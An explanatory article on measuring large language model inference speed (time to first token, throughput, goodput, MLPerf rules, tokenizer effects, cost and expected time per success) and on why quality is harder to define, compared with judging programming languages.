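# Why a general-purpose language model's quality is harder to measure than its speed, and how programming languages pose the same problem

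## Speed, quality and what "general-purpose" means

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece at a time. People who choose between models mostly want to know how fast a model is and how good it is. Two people who time the same model on the same machine, with the same settings and the same prompt (the text a user sends), should get nearly the same figure. If they don't, one of them made a mistake or the conditions differed. But they may disagree about whether the model's answers are good, however carefully they both read them, because one wants a short answer to act on and the other wants the reasoning and the exceptions.

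The models behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are general-purpose, meaning that their makers built them for many uses without knowing in advance what all of those uses would be. This is a large part of why the disagreement about quality is so hard to settle. Programming languages such as Python and Java are general-purpose too, and programmers have argued over their merits for decades.

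### How a model produces a reply

A procedure called a tokenizer first divides text into tokens, the units that a model reads and writes. A common word may be a single token, while a rare word may be several. Each model family may divide text differently, so a thousand tokens can be a different amount of text for one model than for another. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026), a study of how errors spread through a model's calculations, describes how an ordinary processor turns the prompt into tokens, a graphics processor (GPU, a chip that does many calculations at once) runs the model on them, and the ordinary processor turns the new tokens back into readable text. Converting text to tokens and back is a negligible share of the work.

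Given the tokens so far, x₁ to xₙ, the model computes a probability for each token that could come next, written P(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ). The program around the model uses these probabilities to pick a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. *Collaborative Large Language Model Inference via Resource-Aware Parallel Speculative Decoding* (2025) explains that this repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end or the reply reaches a set maximum length. Because the pick can involve chance, the same prompt may produce different replies.

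A language model answers a prompt in two phases. In the first, called prefill, it reads the whole prompt at once and produces the first token of the reply. In the second, called decode, it writes the remaining tokens one at a time, each depending on all the tokens before it. During prefill the system also stores intermediate results for every prompt token in the key-value cache, so that it doesn't have to recalculate them at each step of decode. *HyPAIC* (2026), a design for a personal computer that can run very large models, gives the usual account of what limits each phase: the amount of calculation limits prefill, because the chip works on all the prompt's tokens together, while memory speed limits decode, because the chip must fetch a lot of data to produce each token. A minority of models use diffusion or similar methods, and *From Tokens to Layers* (2025) points out that these don't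 follow the pattern of writing one token after another.

In *Prefill/Decode-Aware Evaluation of LLM Inference on Emerging AI Accelerators*, Usami, Vishwanath and Bethel (2026) ran one model, Llama2-7B, on a single Nvidia A100 GPU and on a GroqRack, a system of 72 accelerator cards from Groq, and timed prefill and decode separately. With one request at a time and prompts of 100 to 1,600 tokens, the GPU produced its first token after about 17 to 104 milliseconds, and the GroqRack after 252 to 4,072. The GroqRack was faster in decode, taking about 3 milliseconds per token while the GPU took 12 to 14.

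Which machine is faster therefore depends on the lengths of the prompt and reply. Usami and colleagues tested only prompts and replies of equal length, but their figures allow rough estimates for other cases. With a prompt of 1,600 tokens and a reply of 100, the GPU would take about 1.5 seconds and the GroqRack more than 4. With a prompt of 100 tokens and a reply of 1,600, the GPU would take about 20 seconds and the GroqRack about 5. Anyone who reports a speed has to state these lengths, the machine and the number of simultaneous requests, but once they do, there is little left to dispute.

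Usami and colleagues fed the model random tokens, made it ignore its own end marker so that every reply had the planned length, and did not check whether the output was correct or made sense. They didn't need to, because they could measure the model's speed without judging the quality of its output.

### What a measurement needs

The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) defines measurement as the process of experimentally obtaining values "that can reasonably be attributed to a quantity". The committee adds that this requires a procedure, a calibrated measuring system, and a description of the quantity that suits the intended use of the result. In everyday terms, a measurement needs a defined quantity, a unit, and a procedure that other people can repeat.

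Speed can meet all of these demands. The quantity might be the time from the start of prefill to the first token, or the number of tokens per second during decode (the next section gives the formulas). Time is measured in seconds. Tokens are counted, and metrologists accept counts too. The draft fourth edition of ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)*, which went to a vote in April 2026, treats them as "quantities with the unit one". The token count depends on the tokenizer, so a careful report also names the tokenizer.

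A repeatable procedure took more effort, and the industry built one, called a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. *MLPerf Inference Benchmark* (2019) introduced one to make speeds comparable across very different machines, and more than 30 organisations and 200 engineers and practitioners worked on it. Under MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines*, a company may compare two results only if they come from the same benchmark and scenario, in compatible versions. In September 2026 the chip maker AMD published, among its *Posts tagged MLPerf*, the software, model files and instructions others need to reproduce its results.

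Quality benchmarks are built the same way. Massive Multitask Language Understanding, a well-known example, has multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, and a model's score is the percentage it answers correctly. Anyone with the questions, the answer key and the same settings can repeat the test, but it is harder to know what the score represents. In the guide *What is model evaluation about?*, OpenEvals advises claiming only that a model is best "on these samples for this specific task" when testing any complex ability, in the hope that the samples are a good proxy for that ability.

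So the dispute about quality begins at the first requirement, the defined quantity. The glossary of NPL India, that country's national measurement laboratory, defines "definitional uncertainty" as the part of a measurement's uncertainty that comes from the limited detail in the definition of the thing to be measured. For speed, a few more details reduce this uncertainty to almost nothing, such as whether the clock starts when the user presses a key or when the request reaches the server. For quality, adding any detail to the definition means choosing a side in the dispute.

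In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to decide why they are testing before they choose a test, and mentions software that screens job applicants. One employer may care most about not missing strong candidates, another about keeping out unqualified ones. If one model lets nearly everyone through and another turns many people away, the employers can agree on every count of right and wrong decisions and still prefer different models.

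It can be just as unclear whether the model or the prompt is at fault. The programmer and blogger ezyang (2025) asked models to rewrite agg, a program that produces GIF images, so that it would output plain text instead. The task leaves some discretion about when the new program should emit a frame, and the model did not reproduce agg's behaviour exactly until the prompt was made more explicit. ezyang kept the vaguer prompt as the test because a user should not have to spell this out, in ezyang's view. Another tester could reasonably look at the same output and conclude that the prompt was incomplete and the model had done nothing wrong.

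Social scientists have met this difficulty with concepts such as democracy and ideology, and *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) proposes borrowing their method. The researcher starts from the "background concept", everything that people may mean by a word, and narrows it to an explicit definition. The researcher then builds an instrument, such as a set of scoring rules, and only then takes measurements. The paper's example is text that demeans social groups. A researcher chooses the groups, lists patterns of language that count as demeaning, such as likening a group to an animal, and has people count the patterns in a model's output. Critics might object to the definition because the list leaves out common slurs, or to the instrument because the counters missed half the cases. More careful counting answers only the second objection. Many published benchmark scores come without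 an explicit definition, so readers can't tell whether they are disagreeing about the definition or the instrument.

People can still measure quality with some confidence where they agree on what a right answer is. In *How Do You Measure AI?*, published in *Communications of the ACM*, Lydia Chilton, a computer scientist at Columbia University, says that generated code is relatively easy to evaluate because one can run it and see whether it did the right thing. An email to a stranger is harder to evaluate because it can look right and still get no reply. Even with code, people agree on how to judge only part of what programmers want. Szych and Schwerk (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Code*, object that existing benchmarks concentrate on whether a solution is correct and neglect the code's quality and usability.

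In a 2021 draft, *Artificial Intelligence Measurement and Evaluation*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) did not believe that anyone could develop a single meaningful metric for all of AI, because AI has so many applications and properties. It also excluded speed testing of AI chips from its programme. In January 2026, when it asked for comments on new guidance in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST wrote that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluation "are only beginning to emerge".

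### The comparison with programming languages

The economic case for general-purpose tools is older than language models. Church and Alonso (2024), in *Emerging trends*, recall that in 1969 the calculator company Busicom hired Intel to build a set of twelve chips for a desktop calculator. Intel instead built one programmable chip, the 4004, which could do all twelve jobs and many others for other customers. Because chips were expensive to design but cheap to copy, selling one chip to everybody was more profitable than designing a special chip for each buyer. Church and Alonso see the same logic in language models, which have become so expensive to train that a maker needs many kinds of customer. As a result, buyers get a product that wasn't designed for their particular task.

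Programming languages pose much the same problem. A programmer can write a web shop, a game or a weather simulation in any of a dozen languages, and timing the finished programs is straightforward. Whether one language is better than another depends on how quickly people learn it, how many mistakes they make in it and how easily a stranger can change the code five years later, and programmers weigh these things differently. In *Benchmarking Languages* (2023), Greg Wilson recalls proposing in the mid-1990s to measure not only how fast a program runs but also how long it takes to write code that reaches half of a machine's rated performance. For many supercomputers that time was effectively infinite, because real applications did not get beyond 10 or 20 per cent. Wilson no longer thinks time to a solution is the right measure, but he still expects to learn from seeing the same problems solved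 in different languages. A later section covers researchers' experiments on such questions.

Strictly speaking, a programming language has no speed. A language is a set of rules that determine which programs are valid and what they mean. Running a program requires an implementation of those rules, either a compiler, which translates the program into machine instructions, or an interpreter, which carries it out directly. Python has several implementations. The standard one, CPython, can take a very different amount of time to run a program than PyPy, which translates heavily used parts of the program into machine code while it runs. "Python is slow" therefore describes an implementation, although a language's rules do affect how fast its implementations can be.

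The same shorthand is common with language models. A model is a large collection of numbers, fixed in training, together with instructions for calculating with them. It has no speed until somebody runs it on particular hardware with particular software, and Llama2-7B ran at two quite different speeds in the experiment by Usami and colleagues. "This model writes 80 tokens per second" therefore describes the model, hardware and software together.

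A programming language's rules define what a program should do, so programmers can show that a compiler's wrong result is a bug. A language model has no such rules for its answers, so the analogy with programming languages is weaker here. How operators run a model can affect its quality as well as its speed. If they store its numbers less precisely to save memory, or make an error in the software that feeds it prompts, its answers may get worse without anyone noticing. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns evaluators about this risk and recommends comparing their first results with scores published by the developer or others.

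The comparison concerns how people judge the two kinds of tool and does not imply that language models are a new kind of programming language. Church and Alonso liken writing prompts to programming a microprocessor, but a prompt lacks the fixed meaning that a programming language's rules give to a line of code.

In both fields, people dissatisfied with general rankings recommend testing candidates on your own work. The Benchmarks Game, a website that publishes timings of small programs in many languages, suggests that a team with an existing application rewrite it in the candidate languages and measure those versions. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, in *my benchmark for large language models*, tests models on the kinds of questions he actually asks, such as fixing bugs in research code, and calls the result "a benchmark for me". Such a test largely avoids disputes over definitions,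 because one person decides what counts as good, but the score may mean little to a reader with different work to do.

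## How a language model's speed is measured

"50 tokens per second" may mean the rate at which one user's reply appears, the average rate including the wait before the reply starts, or a machine's total output for all its users. Each is a valid measurement, but on a single machine the largest can be more than a thousand times the smallest, so engineers use several measures of speed.

### One request from start to finish

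A request starts when a user's program sends a prompt over the network to a server, a machine that runs the model for many users. The server checks that the user has access. If the chips are busy, the request waits in a queue. Then the server runs prefill, which produces the first token, and decode, which produces the rest. Most chat services stream the reply, sending tokens as soon as they are ready, so the user can start reading long before the reply is complete.

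Gaikwad (2026), in *Benchmarking Terminology for Large Language Model Serving*, defines the usual measures. The time to first token covers the network, the queue and prefill:

time to first token = moment the first token arrives − moment the user sends the request

The time per output token is the average interval between tokens after that. For a reply of N tokens:

time per output token = (total time − time to first token) ÷ (N − 1)

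The divisor is N − 1 because N tokens have only N − 1 intervals between them. Rearranging the formula gives the total time:

total time = time to first token + (N − 1) × time per output token

Take a reply of 500 tokens. If the first token arrives after 0.5 seconds and the other 499 follow at intervals of 20 milliseconds, the total time is 0.5 + 499 × 0.02 = 10.48 seconds. After the first token, the reply appears at 1 ÷ 0.02 = 50 tokens per second. Over the whole request the rate is 500 ÷ 10.48 = 47.7. If the queue is longer and the first token takes 5 seconds, the rate after the first token is still 50, but the end-to-end rate falls to 33.4. The first wait weighs more heavily on short replies:

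| Time to first token | Tokens in the reply | Total time | Tokens per second after the first | Tokens per second end to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 500 | 10.48 s | 50 | 47.7 |
| 5 s | 500 | 14.98 s | 50 | 33.4 |
| 0.5 s | 50 | 1.48 s | 50 | 33.8 |
| 5 s | 50 | 5.98 s | 50 | 8.4 |

Which column matters depends on the use. *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Systems* (Agrawal, Kedia and colleagues, 2025) points out that a programmer can do little with half of a suggested line of code and so cares about the total time. Someone in a conversation with a model reads the reply as it appears, and notices the first wait and any pause in the middle. Agrawal and colleagues put typical reading speed at about 6 tokens per second, so a person who reads every word would hardly notice if the model slowed from 50 tokens per second to 25.

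### Many requests at once

A company that runs a model for the public also wants to know how much its machines produce in total. It can measure requests per second, the number of requests the system completes divided by the length of the test, or system throughput, the number of output tokens for all users divided by the same time.

Suppose a machine generates 50 tokens per second for a single user, or 25 tokens per second for each of 32 simultaneous users. With 32 users, system throughput rises from 50 to 800 tokens per second, but each user waits about 20 seconds for a 500-token reply instead of about 10. Most of them still get their replies sooner than if the machine had served them one after another at full speed, in which case the last user would have waited more than five minutes.

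In batching, the machine works on several users' replies in the same step. At each decode step, the chip has to fetch the model's weights (the numbers fixed in training) from memory, which takes most of the step's time. With a batch of 32, the chip fetches the weights once and produces 32 tokens, one for each user. But it also has to fetch every user's key-value cache, and the total size of these caches grows with each user and each token.

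A rough calculation shows the size of both effects. Gaikwad gives this formula for the memory that the caches occupy:

users × tokens per user × layers × 2 × width × bytes per number

A model the size of Llama2-7B has about 7 billion weights and 32 layers, which are its successive stages of calculation. Its width, the count of numbers that represent one token within a layer, is 4,096. At two bytes per number, the weights occupy 14 gigabytes and the cache takes about half a megabyte per token. For one user whose prompt and reply so far total 2,000 tokens, the chip fetches about 15 gigabytes per step. For 32 such users, it fetches about 48 gigabytes. If step time depended only on fetching, each step would take about three times as long but produce 32 tokens instead of one. System throughput would rise tenfold, while each user's rate would fall to about a third.

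The gain has a limit, because the chip eventually runs short of memory for the caches or capacity for the calculations. MLCommons' *MLPerf Endpoints*, a site that charts speed results, describes how throughput rises with the number of simultaneous requests until it levels off at a peak. New requests also delay replies already in progress. If one user sends a very long prompt, the server may pause everyone else's decode to read it. Some servers read long prompts in pieces between decode steps, which shortens the pauses but makes the person who sent the prompt wait longer.

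Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) cites MLCommons results for NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 system that show how much speed can vary with the number of requests handled at once. With 5 requests at a time, the system produced 804 tokens per second, or about 161 per user, and 90 per cent of requests received their first token within 0.2 seconds. With 1,536 at a time, it produced 48,929 tokens per second, but only about 32 per user, and 90 per cent of requests received their first token within 9.2 seconds. An advertisement would probably use the 48,929 figure, but few people would want to wait nine seconds for a chat service to start replying.

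To find out how many users it can serve acceptably, an operator has to decide what is acceptable. Goodput is the number of requests per second that the system completes within stated time limits:

goodput = requests per second × share of requests that meet the limits

Suppose the operator wants the first token within 0.5 seconds and later tokens at average intervals of 50 milliseconds or less. At moderate load, the server completes 10 requests per second and 95 per cent of them meet both limits, so goodput is 9.5 requests per second. At heavier load, it completes 14 requests per second, but the queue has grown and only half meet both limits, so goodput falls to 7 even though throughput has risen.

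A goodput figure means little without its limits, because the choice of limits can change which of two systems ranks higher. Some servers run prefill and decode on the same chips, and others give each phase its own group of chips. According to Nexithon Technologies' account of research on TaiChi, a serving system, sharing chips works better when the limit on the first token is tight and the limit on later tokens is loose, and separating them works better in the opposite case.

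### What changes the result

Longer prompts take longer to process, but sources differ on how much longer. Agrawal and colleagues write that doubling a prompt from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens quadruples the calculation, while Gaikwad describes prefill time, the time taken to process the prompt, as growing roughly in proportion to length. The two accounts suit different prompt lengths. The part of the calculation that compares every token with the tokens before it grows with the square of the length, but it dominates only in very long prompts. The rest grows in proportion to length. For short prompts, processing time can grow less than proportionally. On the GPU that Usami and colleagues tested, a prompt 16 times as long took only about six times as long to process.

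The server may also have processed part of the prompt before. In a long coding session, each request repeats the conversation so far, and a server that has kept the key-value cache can skip reprocessing it. Nexithon Technologies describes a test by WEKA, a data storage company, and Nebius, a cloud company, with 512 simultaneous coding sessions on one eight-GPU server. With extra storage for old caches, the share of successful requests that received a first token within five seconds rose from 44 to 97 per cent. WEKA has an interest in this result, but the mechanism is well understood. A tester who sends the same prompts twice can accidentally get faster results than new prompts would give.

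To put load on a server, testers can either keep a fixed number of requests in progress, sending a new one whenever one finishes, or send requests at a set average rate whether or not the server keeps up. They need the second method to see what happens in an overload, because with the first, a slow server receives fewer requests.

A language model's speed depends on software as well as hardware, so a speed figure for a chip can go out of date within months even though the chip hasn't changed. Between two rounds of MLPerf Inference six months apart, NVIDIA's GB300 NVL72 system went from 2,907 to 8,064 tokens per second per GPU on the model DeepSeek-R1 under one set of time limits. NVIDIA attributes the gain to better software on the same chips.

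Testers also have to choose how to summarise thousands of requests. If 95 of 100 requests wait 0.2 seconds for a first token and 5 wait 10 seconds, the median wait is 0.2 seconds and the average is 0.69 seconds, which matches none of the requests. Engineers therefore report percentiles. The 99th percentile, or P99, is the time within which 99 per cent of requests finish the stage being measured, and here it is 10 seconds. On a busy server the slowest requests get much slower before the typical request does, and MLCommons warns that "measuring averages ignores reality". High percentiles depend on a few rare requests, so measuring them takes a lot of data. Gaikwad asks for at least 1,000 requests for a P99 and 10,000 for a P99.9.

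### Errors in published speed tests

Researchers who build serving software test it against earlier software, and one might expect experts to get this right. Agrawal and colleagues checked the published tests of 12 such systems for eight kinds of error. None of the 12 was free of all eight. Their notes on each system give the following counts:

| Error | Systems, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Too narrow a range of requests | 9 |
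| Averages that can hide waits or pauses | 9 |
| Gains at waits too long for practical use | 8 |
| A typical or extreme figure without the spread | 7 |
| Poor or undocumented tuning of rival systems | 3 |
| Outdated or unsuitable models | 3 |
| No separation of the new idea from better engineering | 2 |
| An unclear or misleading measure | 2 |

Speed tests often used requests whose sizes were far from those in real use. SpotServe used a single size, 512 prompt tokens and 128 reply tokens. One of the two datasets used to test vLLM, now a widely used serving program, had prompts of 19 tokens on average. In records from Microsoft's Azure cloud, the median coding request had a prompt of 1,928 tokens and a reply of 8, and the median conversation request had 928 and 41. Earlier research had found that tuning a server for one kind of request can halve its performance on another.

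Newer tests resemble current use more closely. In the coding and office tasks of MLPerf Endpoints v1.0, from November 2026, the median amount of text the model must take into account grows from about 30,000 tokens at the first response to about 200,000 by the 300th, according to NVIDIA (2026). SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Methodology and Datasets* describes a test that replays the lengths and timing of requests from real coding sessions, with the original text removed.

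Many of the misleading averages came from a measure called normalised latency, the total time divided by the number of output tokens. Agrawal and colleagues imagine two users who each wait 10 seconds in a queue and then receive a token every 20 milliseconds. If one reply has 10 tokens and the other 1,000, the normalised latencies are 1.02 and 0.03 seconds per token. The longer reply looks 34 times better by this measure, although both users waited the same 10 seconds before seeing anything. In one of the team's experiments, on summarising scientific papers, 60 per cent of requests to vLLM waited more than 25 seconds in the queue, but the chart of normalised latency barely showed it.

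Time per output token excludes the wait for the first token but can hide later pauses. This matters for speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all at once. Correct guesses arrive in a burst, but wrong ones cause delays. When Agrawal and colleagues tried it with Llama-3 70B on four GPUs, about three-quarters of the intervals between tokens were close to zero. The median time per output token was 1.3 times lower than without the technique, but the P99 was 1.16 times higher, and the first token came later because the small model had to read the prompt too.

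Reporting latency per prompt token can make an impractically long wait look short. The published figures for LoongServe, a system for very long prompts, were in hundreds of milliseconds per prompt token. With prompts of up to 500,000 tokens, that meant waiting thousands to tens of thousands of seconds for the first token, or several hours at worst.

Comparisons with rival systems can also mislead. vLLM's developers ran every system in their published test with a fixed batch size of 8, which Agrawal and colleagues discovered only by examining the released code. NanoFlow's developers set a better example by testing the parts of their system separately. The whole system had 1.91 times the throughput of its rivals, but they reported that the central new idea contributed only 16 per cent. General engineering accounted for most of the rest.

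Agrawal and several colleagues had built one of the 12 systems, Sarathi-Serve. They found two errors in their own test, which suggests that they weren't lenient with themselves. Some of the verdicts are debatable, especially on how long a wait is practical. They rejected NanoFlow's target of 200 milliseconds per token, but that is 5 tokens per second, only slightly below the reading speed they give. A company that summarises documents overnight could accept far longer waits. A reader who disagrees can apply a different limit if the developers have published the underlying times.

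### Several definitions for one term

People sometimes disagree about speed because they use the same words for different things. Gaikwad, an independent researcher, wrote the terminology quoted above because no standard one existed. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit a draft, and it expires after six months unless its author replaces it. This January 2026 proposal has no official standing, but it usefully lists what can differ between two honest measurements.

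Testers measure the time to first token in different ways. Gaikwad starts the clock when the user's program sends the request, while Agrawal and colleagues start it when the request arrives, which leaves out the time spent crossing the network. Some systems send an empty first token before any text, and the tester has to decide whether it counts. If a service doesn't stream, the whole reply arrives at once, so the time to first token equals the total time. The result also depends on whether the tester times only the program that runs the model or the complete service, including its access checks and safety filters. Gaikwad forbids comparing the two directly.

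The average interval between tokens also needs a definition. Suppose one reply has 1,000 intervals of 20 milliseconds, and another has 10 intervals of 100 milliseconds. The average is 60 milliseconds if each reply counts equally, but about 20.8 milliseconds if each interval does.

The rate per user is ambiguous in the same way. In its MLPerf Endpoints results, which were provisional when published, NVIDIA lists a Vera Rubin system that produced 41,414 tokens per second for 1,024 simultaneous requests, with an "average interactivity" of 50.4 tokens per second per user. Dividing the total by the number of requests gives 40.4. The two figures can both be correct, because an average of each request's own rate need not equal the total divided by the number of requests. But the 32 tokens per second that Nexithon Technologies gives for 1,536 requests matches the simple division, so comparing it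 with the 50.4 would overstate how much the extra load slowed each user.

Gaikwad recommends that testers state their test conditions, including the range of prompt and reply lengths, how requests arrive, the source of the prompts, the tokenizer, the hardware, the software's version and settings, and the precision with which the system stores the model's numbers. Testers should also discard the first minutes, while the system warms up, or report them separately.

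### How a standard test fixes the conditions

MLPerf Inference settles most of these choices in advance. For the round called v6.0, whose results came out in April 2026, MLCommons (2026) added a test with GPT-OSS 120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. The model summarises medical articles, with prompts of 5,000 tokens and replies of 1,250 on average. Companies choose the hardware and much of the software, and compete on throughput within time limits:

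| Scenario | Time to first token (P99) | Time per output token (P99) | Total time for a 1,250-token reply exactly at both limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server | 3 s | 80 ms | 103 s |
| Interactive | 2 s | 15 ms | 21 s |

An offline scenario also measures throughput, but without these limits. With the same 288 GPUs running DeepSeek-R1, NVIDIA reached 2,494,310 tokens per second offline and 1,555,110 in the server scenario, where the limits apply, a drop of 38 per cent.

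A company could cheat in such a contest by storing the model's weights at such low precision that it runs faster but answers worse. MLCommons therefore sets a minimum accuracy. Each system running GPT-OSS 120B must score at least 82.92 per cent on difficult questions in competition mathematics (AIME 2024), 74.95 per cent in graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) and 84.68 per cent in programming (LiveCodeBench v6). The model attempts each question three to eight times because chance affects its answers.

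The accuracy test lets the model reason at length, while the speed test uses a setting with little reasoning, so a company might tune its system differently for each. MLCommons guards against this by repeating the science questions while the system runs as it does in the speed test. Another check requires the average length of the summaries to stay within 10 per cent of a reference version's, because shorter replies would finish sooner.

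These minimum scores show only that a machine is running GPT-OSS 120B faithfully, so that a comparison between machines is fair. They don't measure whether GPT-OSS 120B is a good model. The organisers could set them without debating what makes an answer good, because they needed only a reference version to compare with.

Even under these rules, the results don't give a simple ranking of chips. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* explains that each chipmaker submitted different models, scenarios and sizes of machine. HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) reports that in the next round, in September 2026, a cluster of 512 AMD GPUs had the highest throughput on DeepSeek-R1, while NVIDIA's GB300 entry had 288 GPUs. Because the clusters differed in size, their total throughput alone can't show which company's chip is faster.

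MLPerf Endpoints, which MLCommons first demonstrated in March 2026, replaces the single figure with a curve. Testers repeat the measurement with different numbers of simultaneous requests, and the chart plots system throughput against the rate per user. MLCommons (2026) draws the curve in steps because a smooth line would suggest speeds that nobody had measured. A buyer can then look up the throughput at the rate per user their service needs.

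In the v6.0 round, AMD compared its MI355X with NVIDIA's B200, using eight GPUs of each and the model Llama 2 70B. By AMD's figures, which The Decoder reports, the AMD machine matched the NVIDIA machine's throughput in the offline scenario, reached 97 per cent of it in the server scenario and 119 per cent in the interactive scenario. Two engineers who disagree about which machine is faster may therefore have different scenarios in mind. Once they name the scenario, they can settle the disagreement by looking up the result, and they can run the test again if they doubt it.

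## What tokens per second leaves out

A model that writes 200 tokens per second may well finish a job later than one that writes 80. Each of its tokens may hold less text, it may use more tokens on the same job, and if its answer is wrong, the user has to start again.

### Tokens as a unit of text

To build a tokenizer, engineers usually run a program that turns the most frequent sequences of letters in a large sample of text into single tokens. Text that resembles the sample then splits into fewer tokens than other text of the same length.

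In *The Invisible Language Tax*, Serval (2026) counted the tokens in 1,997 English news sentences with the tokenizers of seven widely used model families. Six produced between 52,000 and 54,000 tokens. The seventh, which Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5 and Fable 5.1 share, produced 84,000. Anthropic doesn't publish this tokenizer, so Serval used the company's counting service, whose counts Anthropic describes as estimates. At these ratios, a Claude model running at 80 tokens per second produces English text about as fast as another model running at 50.

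The differences are larger in some other languages. Serval also counted tokens in professional translations of the same sentences and divided each count by the same tokenizer's count for English:

| Language | Lowest ratio to English | Highest ratio to English |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese (simplified) | 0.95 (DeepSeek) | 1.40 (Mistral) |
| French | 1.31 (Mistral) | 1.58 (Llama 3) |
| Hindi | 1.34 (Gemma 3) | 4.56 (Qwen3) |
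| Khmer | 2.43 (Gemma 3) | 14.32 (Mistral) |

Mistral's tokenizer has the lowest ratio for French and the highest for Chinese and Khmer, so which tokenizer is best depends on the user's language. Much of the gap between languages comes from the text used to train the tokenizer. Serval trained small tokenizers on the same amount of text with different mixtures of French and English. French needed about 1.8 times as many tokens as English when the training text contained no French, but only 1.17 times as many when a quarter of it was French.

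A low ratio to English doesn't always mean a low token count. On another set of 1,000 sentences, French took 1.42 times as many tokens as English with the Claude tokenizer and 1.51 times as many with Llama 3's. But the Claude tokenizer split the French text into 48 per cent more tokens than Llama 3's did. Its ratio was lower because its English count was so high. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, gives the same warning about Claude 4.7 and 4.8, which average 3.1 characters per token in English, while other model families average about 4.2 to 4.8.

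*Inherited Weights* (Câmara, 2026) compared 31 languages using the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and found that Amharic takes 6.8 times as many tokens as English with o200k, a tokenizer OpenAI released in 2024. At 50 tokens per second, an Amharic reader would receive text as slowly as an English reader would at about 7 tokens per second. Since most services charge by the token, the same text would also cost 6.8 times as much.

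### Tokens and time per task

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and services often hide it or show only a summary. The hidden tokens take just as long to produce as visible ones. Some models let the user choose an effort setting, which controls how much they reason. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*, a page of results from a company that tests models, compares the five settings of an OpenAI model from September 2026. The tasks come from the company's Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks into one score:

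| Effort | Tokens per second | Output tokens for the whole index | Seconds to first token of the answer | Minutes per task | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 49 | 10.3 million | 3 | 3.1 | 43 |
| Medium | 46 | 18.2 million | 6 | 6.6 | 52 |
| High | 48 | 25.6 million | 37 | 8.0 | 55 |
| Extra high | 47 | 32.3 million | 97 | 9.4 | 55 |
| Maximum | 45 | 54.3 million | 200 | 19.2 | 57 |

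The number of tokens per second hardly changes, but the time per task grows sixfold. At maximum effort, the user waits more than three minutes for the answer to begin. The usual measure of time to first token can leave out part of this wait, because the first token may belong to the reasoning.

Time per task is a better measure for someone with work to finish. For a single reply, it is the time from the request to the last token. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) began to publish the average time, cost and number of output tokens per task for every model it tests. Among leading models, the time ranged from 1.5 minutes for Grok 4.3 to 13.5 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet took about twice as long as the larger Claude Opus 4.8 (6.4 minutes) because it used more tokens. These times covered only decoding, so a coding agent that also has to run a program would take longer.

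### Cost per task

Providers usually charge more for output tokens than for input tokens, and give a discount on input that is already in their cache. Leaving the discount aside,

cost per task = input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price

A model with a lower price per token can cost more per task. Claude Sonnet 5's standard price was $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, while Opus 4.8 cost $5 and $25. According to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Sonnet 5* (2026), Sonnet 5 nevertheless cost $2.29 per task, about 15 per cent more than Opus 4.8. Since its price per token was 60 per cent of Opus 4.8's, it must have used nearly twice as many tokens, assuming a similar mix of input and output. An introductory discount of a third temporarily made Sonnet 5 cheaper per task.

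Models with the same price per token can also differ in cost per task. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both cost $10 and $50 per million tokens, and Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gave them the same index score. But Astra used 27,000 output tokens per task and cost $3.26, while Fable 5.1 used 78,000 and cost $7.63. Fable's tokenizer produces about 1.6 times as many tokens for English text as most others, which may explain part of the nearly threefold gap in token use but is unlikely to explain all of it.

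The result also depends on the tasks. Eight days earlier, Artificial Analysis (2026) had put the cost of Fable 5.1 at $3.76 per task. The model's price hadn't changed since, but Artificial Analysis had changed the tests in its index. A buyer can use such figures to compare models on the same version of the index, but not to predict the bill for other work.

### Expected time per success

None of these measures depends on whether the answer is right. Mercury 2 was the fastest model in Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models*, at 939 tokens per second, but it was not among the highest scorers. A user who gets a wrong answer quickly may have to try again, so a fairer measure is the average time until the model succeeds.

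Let T be the time per attempt and p the chance that an attempt succeeds. The user always spends T on the first attempt. With probability 1 − p it fails, and the user is back at the start, with the whole expected time E still to go:

E = T + (1 − p) × E

Solving for E gives

expected time per success = T ÷ p

Suppose model A writes 200 tokens per second, uses 12,000 tokens on a task and succeeds 60 per cent of the time. Model B writes 80 tokens per second, uses 3,000 and succeeds 75 per cent of the time. Ignoring the wait for the first token:

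| | Tokens per second | Tokens per attempt | Time per attempt | Chance of success | Expected time per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 200 | 12,000 | 60 s | 60% | 100 s |
| Model B | 80 | 3,000 | 37.5 s | 75% | 50 s |

Model A is two and a half times as fast by tokens per second, but takes twice as long to produce a right answer.

In *Cost-of-Pass*, Erol, El and colleagues (2025) use the same formula with money in place of time. They divide the expected cost of an attempt by its chance of success and call the result the cost-of-pass. If a model can never solve a problem, its cost-of-pass is infinite, so they let a human expert take over wherever that is cheaper. With models from 2024 and early 2025, the cheapest choice depended on the task. For adding two-digit numbers, the small model Llama-3.1-8B cost $0.000048 per correct answer, and OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, cost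 about 400 times as much. For problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, the average cost per correct answer was $15.33 using the cheaper of Llama and the expert on each problem, and $2.85 using the cheaper of o1 and the expert.

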